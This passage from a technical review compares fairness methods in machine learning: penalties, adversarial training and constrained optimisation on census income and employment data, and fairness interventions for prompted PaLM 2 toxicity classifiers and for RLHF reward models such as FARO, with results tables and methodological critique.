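| High income (survey), sex | Ordinary | 81.8% | 9.1 points | 0.15 | 0.080 |
| | Mean-gap penalty | 80.9% | 2.1 points | 0.04 | 0.016 |
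| | Adversary | 78.4% | 0.3 points | 0.03 | 0.005 |
| High income (Adult), race | Ordinary | 85.5% | 19.3 points | 0.65 | 0.200 |
| | Mean-gap penalty | 85.3% | 14.2 points | 0.62 | 0.108 |
| | Adversary | 80.0% | 3.9 points | 0.21 | 0.026 |

On the employment task, both methods nearly closed the gap in decisions, and the penalty kept almost all of the accuracy. But the penalty's scores still had an ABPC of 0.22, which means an ideal adversary could guess a person's sex from the score with 55.6% balanced accuracy, compared with about 51% after adversarial training. The penalty would be the better choice if the employment score had only one use, at one threshold, but the adversary's extra loss of accuracy might be worthwhile if several departments used the score at different thresholds.

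*Retiring △DP* concludes that researchers have underestimated the tension between fairness and accuracy. Some of its evidence for this is weak, because on some datasets the model trained against an adversary had learned almost nothing about the label. With sex as the protected attribute, that model's accuracy on Adult was 76.3%, only slightly above the roughly 75% from predicting a low income for everyone. On a larger census dataset, its accuracy was 93.7%, almost exactly the share of people with the majority label. A model that gives nearly everyone the same decision has a small gap between groups, but its accuracy is little evidence of how much accuracy a better-trained adversarial model would lose. The survey income task is more informative, because accuracy there stayed far above the share with the majority label.

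The penalty may also have been tested over too narrow a range of weights. When the researchers drew trade-off curves, they tried penalty weights only up to 1, whereas *FFB* used weights up to 4 for a penalty of the same kind. For the adversary, they used weights from 10 to 180, compared with 0.2 to 4 in *FFB*. These choices could explain some of the disagreement between the two benchmarks about how well adversaries work.

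Even the gaps left by ordinary training differ between the two studies. On the employment task, the gap between the sexes was 5.5 points in this study, which used 3.2 million records, and 0.6 points in *FFB*, which used about 379,000 records from the same survey.

### A limit against a penalty in neural networks

*Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives the clearest recent comparison of a constraint with a penalty. It trained small networks to predict whether people in the American Community Survey earned more than $50,000. The constraint applied to differences in average loss between groups, because the loss has a usable gradient.

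It tested three kinds of constrained training:

- The augmented Lagrangian method raises a multiplier while the model violates the limit and also adds a squared penalty on the violation. A smoothed version keeps each update close to a running average of earlier models.
- The switching subgradient method checks the limit on a small batch of data. If the batch violates it by more than a tolerance, the next step reduces the violation. Otherwise, the next step reduces the loss.
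- The Stochastic Ghost method solves a small optimisation problem at each step to find a direction that lowers the loss while moving towards the limit.

None of these methods has a proof of convergence that covers this kind of network and constraint.

The main comparison used data from Virginia, with five marital statuses as the groups. The limit allowed each group's average loss to differ from the mean of the group losses by at most 0.05. The penalty added λ times the sum of those same differences, so both methods acted on the same quantity. These are the averages on validation data after 60 seconds of training, with the violation measured for the worst group:

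| Training | Loss | Amount over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.432 | 0.075 |
| Penalty, λ = 0.3 | 0.475 | 0.030 |
| Penalty, λ = 0.4 | 0.512 | 0.001 |
| Penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.550 | 0.000 |
| Switching subgradient, chosen setting | 0.519 | 0.001 |
| Smoothed augmented Lagrangian, four settings | 0.530 to 0.542 | 0.000 |
| Stochastic Ghost, chosen setting | 0.587 | 0.007 |

With the right weight, the penalty was at least as good as the constrained methods. At λ = 0.4, its loss was the lowest of any model that came within 0.001 of the limit. But the range of good weights was narrow. At λ = 0.3, the model clearly broke the limit, and at λ = 0.5, its loss was higher than that of the augmented Lagrangian, a constrained method, at any of the latter's four settings. The augmented Lagrangian's average violation rounded to zero at all four, so it was easier to tune, even though it did not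 produce a better model.

The results of the final runs were also close. The penalised model met every limit on the training data, but on the test data it eventually exceeded the limit for divorced people.

A second experiment, on 17,917 people in Oklahoma, compared white people with everyone else. It is a less direct test because the limit applied to the difference in loss, while the penalty applied to the difference in accuracy and came from the library by Buyl and colleagues. The table gives test results averaged over ten runs. The two parity columns show the average distance of the groups' rates from their mean, so lower is better.

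| Training | Error | Demographic parity measure | Equalised odds measure | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.9% | 0.098 | 0.155 | 0.183 |
| Penalty | 21.1% | 0.091 | 0.141 | 0.059 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 24.4% | 0.058 | 0.114 | 0.158 |
| Smoothed augmented Lagrangian | 22.3% | 0.083 | 0.108 | 0.170 |
| Stochastic Ghost | 23.9% | 0.086 | 0.123 | 0.161 |
| Switching subgradient | 21.2% | 0.103 | 0.168 | 0.018 |

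The augmented Lagrangian methods reduced both parity measures more than the penalty did, but they also made more errors. Because the models balance parity and accuracy differently, the table does not show that either approach is better.

The choice of penalty weight also affected this comparison. The researchers chose a weight of 3 to satisfy the limit, which raised the validation loss from 0.406 to 0.539. A weight of 1 left the loss at 0.406 and halved the violation from 0.020 to 0.010. The smoothed augmented Lagrangian had a loss of 0.447 and a violation of 0.007. Its violation varied between runs by more than the 0.003 separating it from the violation at a weight of 1, so the lighter penalty would have compared well with it.

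The switching method is another example of how a small distance between score distributions does not ensure equal decisions. It had by far the smallest Wasserstein distance, because it squeezed everyone's scores towards the middle, but its decisions were slightly less equal than those of ordinary training.

Limiting the difference in losses between groups also does not limit the difference in their approval rates. In the lending example, the average cross-entropy loss is 0.57 in both groups, because each has 300 people who score 0.8 or 0.2 and 200 who score 0.6 or 0.4. The bank would therefore satisfy even a limit of zero on the difference in losses while approving 60% of group A and 40% of group B.

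### Other direct comparisons

Some studies described earlier also compared constraints with penalties. In tests by Lohaus and colleagues, SearchFair's tuned penalty did as well as the constrained method of Cotter and colleagues. Ramirez and colleagues found constrained training easier to tune. The comparison of optimisation layers with penalties is less informative because its penalties were too heavy.

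Together with the Virginia results, these studies suggest that the methods differ in practice mainly in how a developer finds a good setting. A developer who measures the right gap and tries enough weights can often match a constrained method. A careless choice can give poor results, as it did on the credit data of Song and colleagues.

*Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease* (2025) uses simulations with several groups to compare a penalty with reductions. The penalty reweights individual training examples, so researchers can use it with any learning algorithm that accepts such weights, including a random forest. Reductions can use the same algorithm, which removes one common source of unfair comparisons.

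A constraint can also impose requirements that a penalty on the gap between groups cannot. *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints* (2025) trains models to give every group a prescribed positive rate. A bank could use this method to set the common approval rate itself instead of leaving it to the optimiser.

In one experiment, about 46% of people had a positive label. Prescribing a rate of 50% for both groups gave slightly higher accuracy than requiring exact parity, with similar disparity. Any model that gives both groups a rate of 50% also satisfies exact parity, so the best exact-parity model should have been at least as accurate. The difference therefore reflects imperfect training or chance. When the prescribed rate was 90%, training took more than ten times as long without meeting its stopping condition, and the resulting classifier gave everyone the same decision.

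*ABCFair* (2024) is earlier and covers a wider range of methods, applying ten from all three stages (pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing) to six tabular datasets. The methods were built for different problems, so *ABCFair* lets researchers configure the comparison to suit their own. This makes it more useful as a procedure than as a source of one overall ranking. A practical drawback is that each method must be trained at many strengths to get results at every chosen level of disparity. The benchmark does not cover images or text, and the paper calls for tests on more methods and kinds of data.

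### Text classifiers built on language models

Language models can classify text in response to a question. *Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions* (2024) tested this with PaLM 2, a 2023 Google model that newer ones have long since overtaken. The task was to identify toxic comments in Civil Comments, a public dataset that records which groups each comment mentions.

The researchers built two classifiers. One prompted PaLM 2 to say whether a comment was toxic and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The other was a logistic regression trained on the numbers in the model's last layer.

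Here a false positive is a harmless comment that the classifier flags as toxic. The study calls equal false positive rates "equal opportunity" because the favourable outcome is not being flagged. The prompted classifier was 1.89 times as likely to flag harmless comments about Muslims as harmless comments about Christians, and 1.48 times as likely to flag harmless comments about Jewish people. For the logistic regression, the ratios were 2.24 and 1.71.

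They then tried three remedies:

- **Prompting.** They added a sentence asking the model to be as fair as possible. More specific versions named religion in general or the particular group.
- **Training with a penalty.** They added λ times the maximum mean discrepancy between the scores of harmless comments about the two groups.
- **Post-processing.** They trained a second, smaller model to correct the first one's output, with the same penalty and another term that discouraged large changes.

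The correction is added to the log-odds. If the original probability of toxicity is 0.6, the log-odds are about 0.41. A correction of −0.7 lowers them to −0.29, which corresponds to a probability of 0.43. The comment is then no longer flagged at a threshold of 0.5.

Prompting was not very effective. Some prompts improved accuracy but left the false positive ratio high, while others lowered the ratio but reduced accuracy. Comments about Muslims and Jewish people still had false positive rates about 40% above those for comments about Christians. A prompt also has no equivalent of λ, so a developer can't adjust its strength gradually.

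Post-processing reduced disparity in the prompted classifier without much loss of performance. The training penalty does not apply to that classifier, which involves no training. For the logistic regression, the training penalty generally gave a better trade-off than post-processing. A correction trained on the smaller version of PaLM 2 also reduced disparity in a larger version, but with a greater loss of performance.

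The post-processing method here had to work without knowing which group a new comment mentioned, so it could not set group thresholds. The result therefore does not contradict Cruz and Hardt's finding that group thresholds are hard to beat. Both trained remedies use a weighted penalty, so the study does not compare a limit with a penalty.

The results cover one family of models, one English dataset and a few handwritten prompts. The researchers suggest that larger models might respond better to prompting. The labels are also crude, because a comment counts as toxic if even one rater called it toxic, and this rule could affect comments about some groups more than others.

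### Parity constraints on reward models

Developers often train language models on human preferences. People compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to give the preferred response a higher score. Developers then use those scores to train the language model or to choose among its responses. If the reward model predicts some groups' preferences less well than others', the finished system may also match those groups' preferences less well.

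*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) applies parity constraints to the reward model. Its method, FARO, converts the difference between two responses' rewards into a probability of choosing the preferred one. A difference of 1, for example, becomes a probability of 73%. For demographic parity, FARO requires the average of these probabilities to be nearly equal across groups. Demographic parity means something different here than in lending, because the "positive" outcome is agreement with the human choice. If the average were 75% for one group and 65% for another, there would be a 10-point gap in how well the reward model matches people's preferences.

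FARO uses the proxy-Lagrangian approach of Cotter and colleagues, with one multiplier for each limit. It keeps the number of limits manageable by comparing every group with a single reference group, so ten groups need nine comparisons instead of 45. But two groups can then differ by up to twice the slack, as they can with the reduction by Agarwal and colleagues.

The gap in actual decisions can be larger than the gap in average probabilities, although Choi and colleagues say that the gap in average probabilities is an upper bound. In the lending example, the approval rates differ by 20 points and the average scores by 12.

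Before being tested on language models, FARO was compared with a post-processing method on census employment data. The ordinary model had a demographic parity gap of 3.7 points and an accuracy of 87.7%. The gap was 2.6 points and accuracy 87.9% after post-processing, compared with 0.7 points and 88.9% with FARO. The gaps varied between runs by up to 2.6 points, so FARO's advantage is plausible but not precisely measured.

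The language-model tests used reward models trained on PRISM, a collection of preferences that includes information about the people who gave them. Three small models were tested on BBQ, a set of questions about social groups. The ambiguous questions don't give enough information to identify the person asked about, so the correct answer is "unknown". The bias score measures how far the model's errors follow stereotypes.

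| Model | Bias, original | Bias, FARO with demographic parity | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, FARO with demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 14.7 | 6.8 | 63.9% | 63.2% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 11.9 | 9.2 | 42.1% | 46.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 11.4 | 9.1 | 59.0% | 59.2% |

Bias fell in all three models with little or no loss of accuracy. Versions of FARO with equalised odds also reduced bias, but by less. In a separate test, the reward models chose among ten responses to prompts that mentioned different groups. FARO lowered toxicity a great deal for Gemma but only slightly for the other two models.

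These results don't isolate the effect of the constraint. The comparison is with the original language models, so some of the improvement could come from the extra training on preferences. A reward model trained on PRISM without the constraint would have separated the two effects. The tests also don't include a penalty or an adversary.

Choi and colleagues prove that a language model trained on the fairer reward will be no less fair than one trained on the ordinary reward, apart from a small error. Their main experiments use the reward model to pick responses instead of training a new language model on its scores, so they do not test this result directly.

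Other work on reward models uses penalties and adversaries, often for a different kind of fairness. *Idea*, a position paper, proposes "fairness constraints" that are actually adversarial training, using an adversary to reduce the mutual information between the reward model's scores and sensitive categories, including categories of harm. It reports nearly neutral results on two stereotype tests, and smaller disparities across 19 categories in a safety dataset. *Towards Reward Fairness in RLHF* (2025) treats reward as a resource to divide fairly and tests a penalty and a reweighting method. It deals mainly with rewards that favour longer responses or certain types of question, and includes only a simple check for social bias. Removing a preference for long answers may improve a reward model, but it doesn't show that the model serves different groups of people equally well.
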